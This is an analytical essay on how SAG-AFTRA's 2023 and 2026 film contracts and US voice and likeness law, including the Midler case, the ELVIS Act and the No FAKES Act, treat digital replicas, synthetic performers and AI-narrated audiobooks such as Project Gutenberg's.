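SAG-AFTRA had dealt with AI in audiobooks separately, six weeks before the strike. Its notice *Attention All Members Who Do Audiobook Narration Work* announced a "No Contract, No Work" order against companies that wanted to create and license digital replicas of narrators' voices. Members could not make such agreements with a company until it had a contract with the union. The union's audiobook steering committee had supported the order unanimously. *Global Rule One*, SAG-AFTRA's list of notices under its rule against working for employers without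 union contracts, dates the order to 31 May 2023.

Such an order binds union members, so it works only where a company needs a member's cooperation. It could stop a well-known narrator from selling a clone of her voice on poor terms, but it could not stop a company from licensing a non-member's voice or using a synthetic voice it already had, as Project Gutenberg and Microsoft did that July. Film actors had more leverage because the studios needed thousands of union members on set, and the strike had halted most productions.

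The proposal closest to book narration was SAG-AFTRA's request for minimum terms for audio description narrators, who tell blind and partially sighted viewers what is happening on screen during gaps in the dialogue. The studios rejected the request, and by 13 July the union had withdrawn it, saying it would pursue the matter "in other avenues". In its chart, the union listed the request separately from its AI proposals, under a heading for respect and fairness that also covered late pay and hair and make-up.

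The union's summary of the proposal did not mention synthetic speech, although software could do describers' work more easily than it could replace an actor on screen. Minimum terms would have helped describers whom the studios hired at low rates, but would not have required studios to hire any. Higher rates for people would also have made synthetic voices look cheaper.

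## What the 2023 and 2026 contracts say

The actors won most of what they asked for on consent but almost nothing on AI training. Their new contract took effect on 9 November 2023, the day the strike ended, according to SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023). The AI terms depend on whether a digital performer copies a real person and, if so, how the copy was made.

An employment-based digital replica is a copy of a principal actor's voice or likeness that the producer makes in connection with the actor's job on a particular production. A background actor's replica is the equivalent for an extra. An independently created digital replica is made outside any such job. For example, an actor might have a copy of herself made and license it to a film she never works on. Digital alteration changes a performance that the actor gave. A synthetic performer is a digital character that looks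 human, resembles no recognisable actor and is not voiced by a person.

The table gives the 2023 rules, mainly from SAG-AFTRA's member guide *Digital Replicas 101*. Schedule F covers better-paid performers and was a point of dispute in the last days of the strike.

| Category | Consent | Pay | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica | The actor's, for each project | Same film: the days the actor would have worked. Other films: negotiable, but at least the day performer minimum | Schedule F performers; work the actor's fee already covers; scenes the actor also performed in person |
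| Background actor's replica | The actor's, for each project | Same film: nothing beyond pay for the scan. Other films: negotiable, but at least the background minimum | Minor changes |
| Independently created replica | The performer's | Negotiable, with no minimum | Satire, criticism, docudrama, biography and similar uses that the First Amendment protects |
| Digital alteration | The actor's | No separate fee, but an extra whom the producer alters to speak becomes a day performer | Editing, timing, pitch, clarity, effects, dubbing and "similar purposes" |
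| Synthetic performer | None, but the producer must notify the union and bargain | Whatever the two sides agree | None needed |

To obtain consent, the producer must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms, and the actor must sign or initial that passage separately. A sentence placed within the standard terms no longer counts, which answers Crabtree-Ireland's complaint of July 2023 about "fictional consent". A producer can still refuse to hire an actor who declines a scan, according to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*. The union added that studios had already made scanning a condition of work, and that actors would now at least hear about it in advance.

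### One actor and two films

Suppose that a studio hires an actor for two days on film A at $1,500 a day and wants to scan her on a third. It must tell her at least 48 hours ahead, or when it hires her if there is less time than that. She has no other work that day, so the scan earns her a full day's pay. The studio then uses the replica in scenes that would have taken her three more days. It has to estimate those days in good faith and pay for each one at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. Her pay for film A is therefore

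(2 + 1 + 3) × $1,500 = $9,000

and she receives residuals on both her own performance and the replica's.

A year later, the studio wants to use the replica in film B. It owns the scan, because an employer owns everything it makes from an actor's work on a film. But SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that the studio cannot use the scan on another project without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. The union compares this with residuals, which studios have agreed to pay actors when they show a film again, even though they own the film.

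Before a studio uses an actor's replica in film B, she must give consent that describes film B. The studio could have collected that consent in her film A paperwork only if it was also employing her on film B and the paperwork named film B and described what the replica would do in it. This exception is meant for cases such as a trilogy, and is much narrower than the "entire cinematic universe" that the union said the studios were demanding in October.

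If she agrees, the fee is negotiable but can't be lower than the day performer minimum. The guide sets a number of days only for film A, so she has to argue for herself how many days the replica's work on film B is worth. If she refuses, she loses only that fee.

The result changes if film A paid her more than $60,000 and put her on Schedule F. Her fee would then cover the scan and every use of the replica in film A. The union's side had said that the studios wanted to pay such performers once and reuse the scan for free. Under the final terms, the studio would still need her permission to use the replica in film B, but the contract would not guarantee her a minimum payment for it.

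The rules are less settled when an actor dies or a studio goes bankrupt. Consent the actor gave before her death does not automatically end, but any new use needs permission from her estate, or from the union if nobody can find a representative. If a bankrupt studio sells the scan, SAG-AFTRA holds that the buyer must get the actor's consent, but it told members that bankruptcy law may allow exceptions.

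### Extras

Extras got worse terms than principal actors for the use of their replicas within the same film. The contract does not require the producer to pay an extra for the days it uses her replica, but it forbids using the replica to avoid hiring her. SAG-AFTRA told members that if a production would have hired an extra for a week, it cannot scan her on Monday and send her home.

This rule is hard to enforce because only the producer knows how many days it would have hired her for. A producer who planned a digital crowd from the beginning can say that it never needed her for the rest of the week. For principal actors, the contract avoids that argument by requiring the producer to estimate the days and pay for them. A second, firmer safeguard bars producers from using replicas to meet the daily minimum of union extras. If a producer uses an extra's replica in a principal role, the extra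 gets a principal's pay for the days the role would have taken.

Prince Royal, the extra on *The Flash*, had wanted studios to delete the scans they already held. The union's bulletins suggest that a studio may keep such a scan but must get his consent for any new use. SAG-AFTRA also considers the old fine print about a performer's "simulated likeness and voice" void, though it acknowledged in 2023 that no arbitrator had ruled on this.

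### Voices and training

The definitions cover voice as well as likeness, so a studio that clones an actor's speech needs the same consent and owes the same pay as one that copies a face. Animation actors work under separate agreements that gave them "certain additional rights", according to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024). Members ratified new four-year versions of these agreements in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

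However, the exemptions let a producer make some changes without asking, including adjustments to pitch or tone and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". A studio could probably smooth a narrator's misread line, but it could not turn a few lines into a new speech, because the narrator would never have performed that material.

A synthetic performer may copy only part of an actor, as with the character who has Brad Pitt's smile. A producer needs an actor's consent if it builds such a character by prompting the software for that actor's eyes, nose, ears or mouth. The members' guide says consent is needed if the prompt uses the actor's name or facial feature. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) says the prompt must use both, and the result must be recognisable. On that narrower reading, a producer who described a famous smile without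 naming the actor would not need consent, unless the whole character resembled the actor. The list of features does not include voices, so an actor whose voice was used in a blend would have to show that the result amounted to a replica.

The 2023 contract did not mention AI training. SAG-AFTRA told members that it could not get an outright ban in that round. It said it had kept the right to contest training, as the writers had, "although it will not be expressly referenced in the contract". It planned to return to the subject once the courts and the US Copyright Office had considered it. Until then, an actor could stop a studio from using her replica in another film, but the contract gave her no way to stop it from training a system on a film she had appeared in.

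### The case against the deal

Fortune reported that control over AI became the main source of dissent during the vote. *Some Object to the AI Provisions of the SAG-AFTRA Tentative Television Deal* (2023), a note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gives two of the objections. Some members thought digital doubles would take work from other actors, since a star with a double may fill two roles at once. Others objected to the contract allowing synthetic performers at all.

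The star agrees to the double and earns money from it, but the actor who would otherwise have played the part has no say, so consent doesn't resolve either objection. Narrators have the same problem with cloned celebrity voices.

Union leaders replied that without the clause on synthetic performers, companies could have replaced every actor without telling anyone. They also pointed to US labour law, which requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but lets them decline to discuss other matters. Some AI issues fall into each category. A ban also would not bind companies that have no contract with the union.

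The argument about a total ban is convincing, but the critics were right that the protection was weak. The union had a right to notice and to "bargain in good faith over appropriate consideration", but it had no veto. The union did not explain in its materials what would happen if the talks failed.

Somebody also tried to influence the vote with a deepfake video of Crabtree-Ireland making false statements about the contract. Tens of thousands of people saw it before Instagram removed it five days later, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. Members ratified the contract on 5 December with 78.33 per cent in favour, the law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported. They were voting on the whole package, including more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding, so some who disliked the AI terms probably voted yes.

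### "Significant additional value"

The next negotiations were much calmer. They began on 9 February 2026, paused in March and ended on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). By then studios had seen a likely example of a synthetic performer, the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood. The union had been expected to propose a "Tilly Tax", which would require any production using such a character to pay into a fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources said the idea was a non-starter because the studios still regarded the use of synthetic performers as hypothetical.

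The two sides agreed on a test instead. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a digest for actors' agents, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The comparison includes digital replicas, so a producer has to show that the synthetic performer offers something that neither an actor nor a consenting actor's replica could.

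The replica comparison is the strongest part of the test. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetics by pointing to scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. A replica of a real actor can also perform such scenes, including a fall from a building, and that actor gets paid. Crabtree-Ireland thought a synthetic might be justified where the character is artificial.

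A producer that wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union, make its case and bargain for about 26 days. If the producer goes ahead without meeting these commitments, the union may take the dispute to a neutral arbitrator for a ruling. The union can seek damages that are "not necessarily" limited to what a human performer would have earned.

That wording matters a great deal to the economics. Let *w* be the cost of hiring a person, *s* the cost of the synthetic, *q* the chance that the union wins and *D* the damages. Ignoring delay and legal fees, a producer who breaks the rule still expects to save money if

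*s* + *q* × *D* < *w*

Suppose a role would cost $50,000 with an actor and $5,000 with software. If damages equalled the actor's pay, the producer would save money on average by using software unless the union's chance of winning was above 90 per cent. If damages were three times the pay, that threshold would fall to 30 per cent. Under a Tilly Tax, the synthetic performer would have cost $55,000 every time, eliminating the saving without arbitration.

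Nobody has defined "significant additional value", according to TheWrap. A studio might argue that money saved on one role and spent on better effects adds value to the film, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether that counts. Crabtree-Ireland sees the vagueness as useful, because a company that cannot predict the ruling takes a risk. That risk would deter a cautious studio with a schedule to keep, but the deterrent would weaken if a studio won the first arbitration and could cite it as precedent in the next.

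The union's leaders expect the test and the arbitration clause to confine synthetics to a few edge cases, according to RedShark News. Crabtree-Ireland told the podcast that a complete ban would only have given an advantage to AI companies outside the union's reach. The test also covers less than the phrase "AI actor" implies, because a synthetic must give the clear impression of being a human performer and have no human voice. A generated character with a hired voice actor therefore falls outside the test, and the voice actor's work falls under the ordinary terms. The definition seems to be written for visible characters, and it is unclear how it would apply to an unseen synthetic narrator in a film.

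### New limits on replicas

Most of the other changes in 2026 close gaps in the rules on replicas.

| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, with no scan | Not spelled out | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Independently created replica | No minimum pay | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals |
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
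| Use during a strike | Allowed as far as the actor had already consented | Barred where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Storage | No rule | Access only for people with a business need, and reasonable security |
| Sale of the replica | Duties pass to the buyer, in the union's view | Seller stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer |
| Reason for scanning | None required | An "articulable business reason", which the producer need not volunteer |

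The protection for replicas made without a scan is probably the most important of these. Many of the 2023 safeguards take effect when an actor is scanned in person, so a producer who used software to build a replica from footage already shot could have argued that they did not apply.

Another change limits digital alteration. Producers may alter a performance without new consent as long as they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Previously, a studio could in theory have written new dialogue months after filming and claimed that the altered scene matched the script. Now the script must be one the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene.

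The rule on dubbing lets an actor decide whether her voice is used in the Spanish version. It does not protect the Spanish dubbing actor, who loses the part if the original actor agrees.

Under the training clause the union obtained, a producer that licenses performances to an outside company to train a generative system must notify the union in writing and, on request, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The duty applies only when the producer is paid, the company is unaffiliated, and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trained its own private model on its own films would not have to give notice under this clause. The clause also does not require the actors' consent or that any of the money reach them. The union will know more about such deals than it did in 2023, which may help it in the next negotiations.

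The 2026 contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, a year longer than usual, and the union is unlikely to be able to strike over film and television AI terms before it ends. The studios proposed the longer term for stability, and the union says it agreed only after they made it worthwhile (SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026)). Minimum pay rises by 3 per cent a year, or about 12.6 per cent over the four years, and the union's two pension plans will merge.

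Members approved the contract on 4 June by 91.42 per cent to 8.58, with 19.25 per cent of ballots returned (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). About 17.6 per cent of eligible members therefore voted for it. The Associated Press (2026) reported that ratification was widely expected, which may explain the low turnout. Because so few members voted, the result is a poor measure of how they felt about the AI terms.

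### Narrators' contracts

None of these rules covers audiobooks, which fall under the union's separate agreements with publishers and producers. SAG-AFTRA says those agreements guard against the creation or use of digital replicas "without informed consent and bargaining". If a publisher violates this protection, the union will pursue the case at no cost to the narrator. The agreements also provide for bargaining and payment when a publisher reuses a recording in other media.

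That gives a union narrator roughly the same consent rights as a film actor, though individual agreements may differ. The union's description does not mention AI training or synthetic voices that copy nobody, even though most narrators are more likely to lose a job to such a voice than to a copy of their own. A film producer who wants a wholly synthetic actor must now notify the union and justify the choice, but nothing in the description suggests that an audiobook publisher must do the same before using a stock AI voice.

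One of the film terms affects audiobooks. If a studio uses a film actor's replica in a field that another SAG-AFTRA agreement covers, that agreement's minimums apply. For example, a studio that cloned an actor's voice for a film and wanted it to read the tie-in novel would need the actor's consent and would owe at least the audiobook rate, which presumably depends on the publisher.

SAG-AFTRA's "No Contract, No Work" order of May 2023 restricts voice replicas and bars members from helping companies without a union agreement to train AI systems for audiobooks. Members who disobey risk discipline. The order also restates the rule that members may not work in film, television, commercials or video games without a union contract. That list omits audiobooks, which implies that members may still narrate for a publisher without a union contract if the job involves no replica or training.

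Many narrators, particularly those who work for self-published authors, have no union agreement. They are protected only by their own contracts and the unsettled law on imitating voices. Crabtree-Ireland warned non-union performers in 2026 to be careful about the AI rights they sign away, because companies were moving quickly to secure them. He also supported the No FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give people a property right in their voice and likeness and require social media platforms to take down unauthorised replicas after notice. The bill would cover narrators without a union contract, but only against copies of their own voices.

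## How reading an old book aloud differs from owning a performer's likeness

The best-known dispute of the 2023 strike, over whether a studio could scan an extra and use the scan forever, was about copies of particular people. Nobody has identified a person whose voice the Gutenberg recordings copy, and they are more like what the film contracts call a synthetic performer. The table compares the narration with digital copies of real people and with synthetic performers.

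| Point | Gutenberg narration | Actor's digital replica | Synthetic screen performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose property the maker uses | Nobody's, since the text is in the public domain | The actor's voice or likeness, in a scan the studio owns | Nobody's that a viewer could point to |
| Whether it copies an identifiable person | No, though an unnamed actor probably supplied the voice | Yes | No |
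| Employer and contract | None between Project Gutenberg and any narrator | A studio and a union contract | A studio and a union contract |
| How long the right lasts | The copyright in the text is over | For the actor's life, and after death under the contract and some state laws | No personal right; the union's terms run to June 2030 |
| Who can refuse | Nobody | The actor, then the estate | No single actor, though the union can take a dispute to an arbitrator |
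| Who can bargain | Nobody | The actor and the union | The union |

The narration is similar to the synthetic performer in what it copies, but the employment situation is different. Film studios regularly hire actors and have to deal with their union. Project Gutenberg had never hired narrators, so a narrators' strike would not have hurt it. Freelance narrators who agreed on a minimum fee would also risk breaking US competition law, because its exemption for unions generally covers employees, not independent contractors.

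Microsoft probably built the neutral voice from an actor's studio sessions, and that actor may be in the scanned extra's position. A voice built that way would not meet the description of a synthetic performer in SAG-AFTRA's April 2024 bulletin, "wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer". If the actor recorded for, say, 35 hours, the collection contains 1,000 hours of speech for every hour recorded. An actor who received only a session fee could complain much as the extras did, though the contract is not public and the fee may have been generous. Other narrators have a different grievance, because the voice competing with them is not based on their own.

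### The text, the recording and the voice

An audiobook can involve separate rights in the text, the recording and the narrator's voice. The rights in the text of Austen's novels have expired. A narrator may have rights in her voice even if her publisher owns the recording.

Copyright in a recording is narrower than copyright in a book. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*, the owner controls copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording". Copying a narrator's audio file therefore infringes, but making a new recording that imitates her accent, pace and character voices does not. The University of Oregon's *Sound Recordings*, a textbook chapter, traces the rule to the Sound Recording Act of 1971. According to the congressional committee's note on the rule, even a performer who "deliberately sets out to simulate another's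 performance as exactly as possible" does not infringe, a passage Noonan (1988) quoted in *Midler v. Ford Motor Company*.

In 1971 an imitation required a skilled mimic and a studio, so the rule allowing imitations did performers little harm. A voice clone reading a book its model has never heard also makes new sounds, so the rule appears to protect it. Copying a narrator's recordings to train the software is a separate act, and the courts have not settled whether it infringes copyright.

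State law can protect the voice itself. In the Midler case, an advertising agency hired an imitator only after Midler's manager had turned the agency down. Judge John Noonan found that Midler had a claim, but he limited his ruling to cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

Most narrators would struggle to meet those conditions. Few have widely known voices, and a company that trained on thousands of recordings can deny that it set out to imitate anyone. Noonan also accepted that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives immunity to a use whose purpose is "informative or cultural", and a publisher could claim that purpose for a reading of Austen more easily than an advertiser could for a car commercial. Even a narrator who won might not receive much. Noonan equated the value of Midler's voice with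 what the market would have paid her to sing the commercial, and by that measure the maker of a clone that reads a seven-hour book would owe the narrator $1,750 at the union minimum.

Narrators are better placed than Midler was to claim unfair competition. She had no such claim because she did not make television commercials, so the imitation could not harm her market. Noonan contrasted her with the comic actor Bert Lahr, who objected when an advertiser gave a cartoon duck an imitation of his voice. An appeal court had decided in 1962 that such an imitation could saturate Lahr's audience and shrink his market. A cloned voice that reads audiobooks competes in the same market as the narrator it imitates.

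WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?* also discusses *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a 2006 case in which Sony had licensed a sample of a recording by the singer Debra Laws. The appeals court that had decided Midler's case held that copyright law displaced Laws's claim over her voice. A performer can therefore have a stronger claim against an imitator than against someone who uses her real recording with its owner's permission, which matters to narrators whose publishers own their audiobooks.

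The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) rejected some lawyers' concern that the federal rule allowing imitations might override state voice laws altogether. Skadden's *Copyright Office Advocates for Federal 'Digital Replica' Law* (2024) quotes the Office calling such concerns "misplaced" because a voice is not a work of authorship. Judge Breyer reasoned similarly two years later when he sent David Greene's suit against Google back to a state court.

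### Tennessee, California and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), which took effect in July 2024, gives individuals a property right in their voices. The right covers simulations of a voice, including computer-generated ones, as well as the actual voice.

California and New York have had nearly identical rules on contracts for digital replicas of performers since January 2025. A clause that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for her. These laws matter most to people without a union agreement, including many audiobook narrators. A self-published author or small producer who hires a narrator without a lawyer can still comply by describing the uses specifically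 enough.

A second California law, also from 2025, requires consent from the holder of a dead performer's rights before anyone uses a replica of that performer in a film or sound recording. It closes the gap in protection for new films that Variety described during the strike, and it also covers audiobooks, since they are sound recordings.

New York also has an older privacy statute, which the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage used against Lovo. Legislators had amended it to protect digital replicas of dead performers, and Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) reports that Lovo's main defence was that the statute therefore did not cover replicas of living ones. Judge Oetken replied that the statute had always covered living people and that a voice clone is a recognisable representation of a person. In the opinion, the Southern District of New York (2025) contrasted copyright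 and trademark law with the state statute, which legislators had "tailored to balance the unique interests at stake". Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity), calls the opinion a "useful map".

In New York, a fashion model's consent to a replica must be separate from her agency agreement and must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration, according to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *New York Regulates AI Generated and Posthumous Images* (2026). A narrator gets terms that detailed only if she or her union negotiates them.

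### What the No FAKES Act would add

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), drops most of the conditions that make Midler's case hard to use. It would give every individual, famous or not, control over any computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable" as that person's voice or likeness. A living person could license this right but not sell it outright. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the uses with reasonable specificity, and last no more than ten years. After death, the right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years after the death, as long as they kept the voice or likeness in authorised public use.

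According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), the newest version of the bill, unlike earlier ones, lets people contest a demand to take down material they posted. This matters when someone mistakenly makes a claim against a recording that doesn't copy anyone's voice. But the person who posted it must have the objection notarized, and a hobbyist who uploaded a free reading of Dickens may not bother.

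The anti-deepfake bill has broad support. An open letter from SAG-AFTRA's members drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although some senators still had free-speech concerns (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The House committee had not taken up its own version.

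On 30 September the bill's Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it without a formal vote, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz objected, asking whether satire or the AI videos that President Trump shares might break the law, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill has exclusions for satire, parody, news and criticism, so his objection is about whether people would feel safe relying on them. *First Amendment Concerns Delay Radio's AI Deepfake Shield* (Coats, 2026) describes the bill as stalled. This is the fourth version in about three years, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a fifth.

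Until then, state laws remain the practical protection. Donaldson notes that the bill would preserve any state claim that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's, but would override later state laws on replicas.

### Whether anyone owns a machine's reading

US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where an inventor had named his software as the author of an image. *AI and Copyright Law*, a legal overview, reports the Copyright Office's view that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result. People can still own what they contribute, such as a substantial edit or a creative selection and arrangement.

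A human narrator contributes a performance, and her producer may contribute editing. Walsh and colleagues chose a voice and wrote rules for selecting the text to read, but software supplied the pauses and stresses. The Gutenberg recordings therefore probably have no copyright of their own in the United States, and the open licence the project released them under may have been unnecessary. Project Gutenberg wanted people to copy the files, so the lack of copyright does it no harm.

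A seller might care more, because if a synthetic *Odyssey* has no copyright, a competitor could lawfully resell the same audio unless copy protection or shop terms prevented it. But this does little to help narrators, because copying saves the competitor almost nothing. At $20 per finished hour for software, a new synthetic reading of a seven-hour classic costs $140. For a copyrighted novel, the lack of copyright in the audio matters little, since the author can stop unauthorised copies through the rights in the text.

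The law may differ in other countries. German law gives the producer of a sound recording a right that does not depend on authorship, and Argon might be able to claim it for its half-hour classics. Argon's editors may also own the revisions they make to the shortened texts.

### Five cases

No law gives a narrator a way to stop a neutral synthetic voice from reading Austen. The text is free to use, the software copies no recording of the novel, and listeners cannot tell whose voice it is. Only the actor who supplied the voice might object, and that actor's contract would probably decide the matter. The No FAKES Act would help the actor only if the voice were readily identifiable, and its definition leaves open whether recognition by friends and colleagues is enough. Even if the voice were identifiable, Project Gutenberg might escape liability because the bill excludes non-profit libraries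 with a public-service mission, open collections, and staff or volunteers who do a library's professional work, an exclusion Microsoft could not use.

When a company uses a licensed clone of a famous voice to read Austen, the person with that voice has agreed, as Michael Caine did, but other narrators have no say. The bill limits licences to ten years, but it lets a company go on using recordings made under a licence after the licence ends, in line with its terms. The Gutenberg audiobook project made 5,000 audiobooks in a little over two hours. At that speed, a company could record all 70,000 of Project Gutenberg's books in about thirty hours, during the last week of a ten-year licence, and then sell them indefinitely. The bill doesn't cap the number of titles or set an end to sales, so the actor would have to negotiate one of those limits.

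If a company trains a synthetic voice on a narrator's recordings without permission, her legal options depend on whether listeners can recognise her in it. If they can, she can use New York's privacy statute or the ELVIS Act, or try Midler's rule in California. If the software has blended her voice with thousands of others, she has only the disputed claims about training, and those may belong to her publisher, which often owns the recordings.

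A LibriVox volunteer has given up copyright in her recordings but would still have a claim to her voice under the federal bill, even if she had never earned money from it. Under the bill, the developer who cloned five volunteers' voices for his Plato game would have needed signed permission from each of them if players could readily identify the voices. Under current law, he may not have needed permission, depending on the state.

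**A studio reuses an actor's scan in a second film.** The actor has the most protection of anyone in the five cases, because the union contract requires her consent to each new project. The bill would leave those terms in place, because its licensing rules, including the ten-year limit, do not apply where a union contract already deals with replicas.

An actor's rights in her likeness could also outlast the film's copyright. A studio film from 2023 enters the US public domain in January 2119. If one of its actors dies in 2078 and her heirs keep renewing, the bill would protect her likeness until 2148. For 29 years anyone could copy and screen the film, as anyone can now read Austen aloud, but nobody could use a digital replica of her in a new scene without permission. Likewise, Project Gutenberg's use of a public-domain text would have been lawful even if it had unlawfully cloned somebody's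 voice to read it.

**A studio uses a wholly invented screen performer.** The law gives no individual a claim here either, unless the character resembles someone. Only the union can object, under the 2026 contract's test of "significant additional value", and only against companies that have signed that contract. The studio may also own less than usual, because a face that software generated from a prompt has no human author, though copyright could still protect the script and any human design work.

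The law treats an invented synthetic performer the same way as a neutral AI voice reading Austen. No performer can show that either one copies them, so none has a right to refuse. The two cases differ because the union's contract with the studios covers synthetic performers. Without that contract, nobody could stop a studio from casting one, just as nobody could stop Project Gutenberg from releasing audiobooks read by an AI voice.

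### Copying and replacement need different remedies

One objection is that this distinction doesn't help actors who lose work, since an actor whose part goes to a digital character is out of work whether or not the character has a real person's face. The union's chief negotiator, Crabtree-Ireland, has made a similar point about the technology. Fuster quotes him as seeing "very little distinction" in capability between replicas and synthetics, the main difference being that a union performer consents to a replica and is paid for it.

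Strong rights over digital copies of performers may even lead producers to replace more performers. A producer who must pay for a replica but not for an invented performer has a financial reason to invent one. The film contract's test for synthetic performers guards against this, but SAG-AFTRA has described no such test for audiobook publishers. Stricter rules on cloned narrators could therefore steer publishers towards anonymous stock voices.

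The objection is right about the lost wage. But losing income and having one's voice copied can happen separately, and a remedy for one can be useless against the other. The LibriVox volunteer who feared that a clone of her voice might read something offensive had no wages to lose. A beginner who never gets a first job because an author chose Virtual Voice has lost income, although nobody copied her voice. Lehrman and Sage may have suffered both harms, if clients bought the clones instead of hiring them.

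Requiring consent and payment makes sense for a performer whose voice is copied, but not for narrators who are replaced, because a synthetic reading of *Frankenstein* could displace any one of thousands of them. Requiring permission from all of them would amount to a ban, and there is no particular narrator to pay. A tax or a disclosure label, meanwhile, would do little for a performer whose voice was cloned. Stephen Fry would have had the same complaint if the documentary had disclosed that software was speaking in his voice.

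One way to address replacement is to limit when a company may use a synthetic voice. The union could ask audiobook publishers for a test like the one in film, requiring them to show why neither a narrator nor a consenting narrator's clone could do the job. Most of the Gutenberg titles would pass easily because nobody was going to pay for a reading, but *Frankenstein* might not. Project Gutenberg hires no narrators, so only legislation could impose the test on it. A law that stopped a charity from publishing a reading of a public-domain novel would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

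A levy would work through price, as the proposed Tilly Tax would have done in film. In the invented example where a publisher could afford to pay a narrator no more than $195 per finished hour, a levy of $55 on each synthetic hour would raise that limit to the union minimum of $250. The trouble is what it would do to everyone else. It would have cost the Gutenberg project

35,000 × $55 = $1.925 million

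so free releases would need an exemption. It would also add $385 to the cost of a seven-hour Virtual Voice book. If only four in a hundred of those authors would otherwise have hired somebody, the levy could save at most four jobs for every hundred books it burdened, and many of those books would simply lose their audio editions. A levy on income would be gentler but would raise almost nothing. Ten per cent of the $730,000 that publishers reported from AI narration in 2025 is $73,000, enough to pay narrators the union minimum for about 42 seven-hour books.

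Labels cost much less and don't require an identifiable victim or an employer. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisements to disclose synthetic performers, but it exempts audio advertisements, where synthetic voices compete most directly with voice actors. The audiobook trade already has catalogue codes for synthetic voices, and a law could require shops to show these codes to customers.

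A label that distinguishes AI from human narration helps narrators only as much as listeners care about the difference, and many seem to care more before they start listening than afterwards. It would do little against a free Gutenberg recording, whose main advantage is its price. It could do more on a subscription service that offers both AI and human readings of a book, where listeners can choose the human one at no extra cost.
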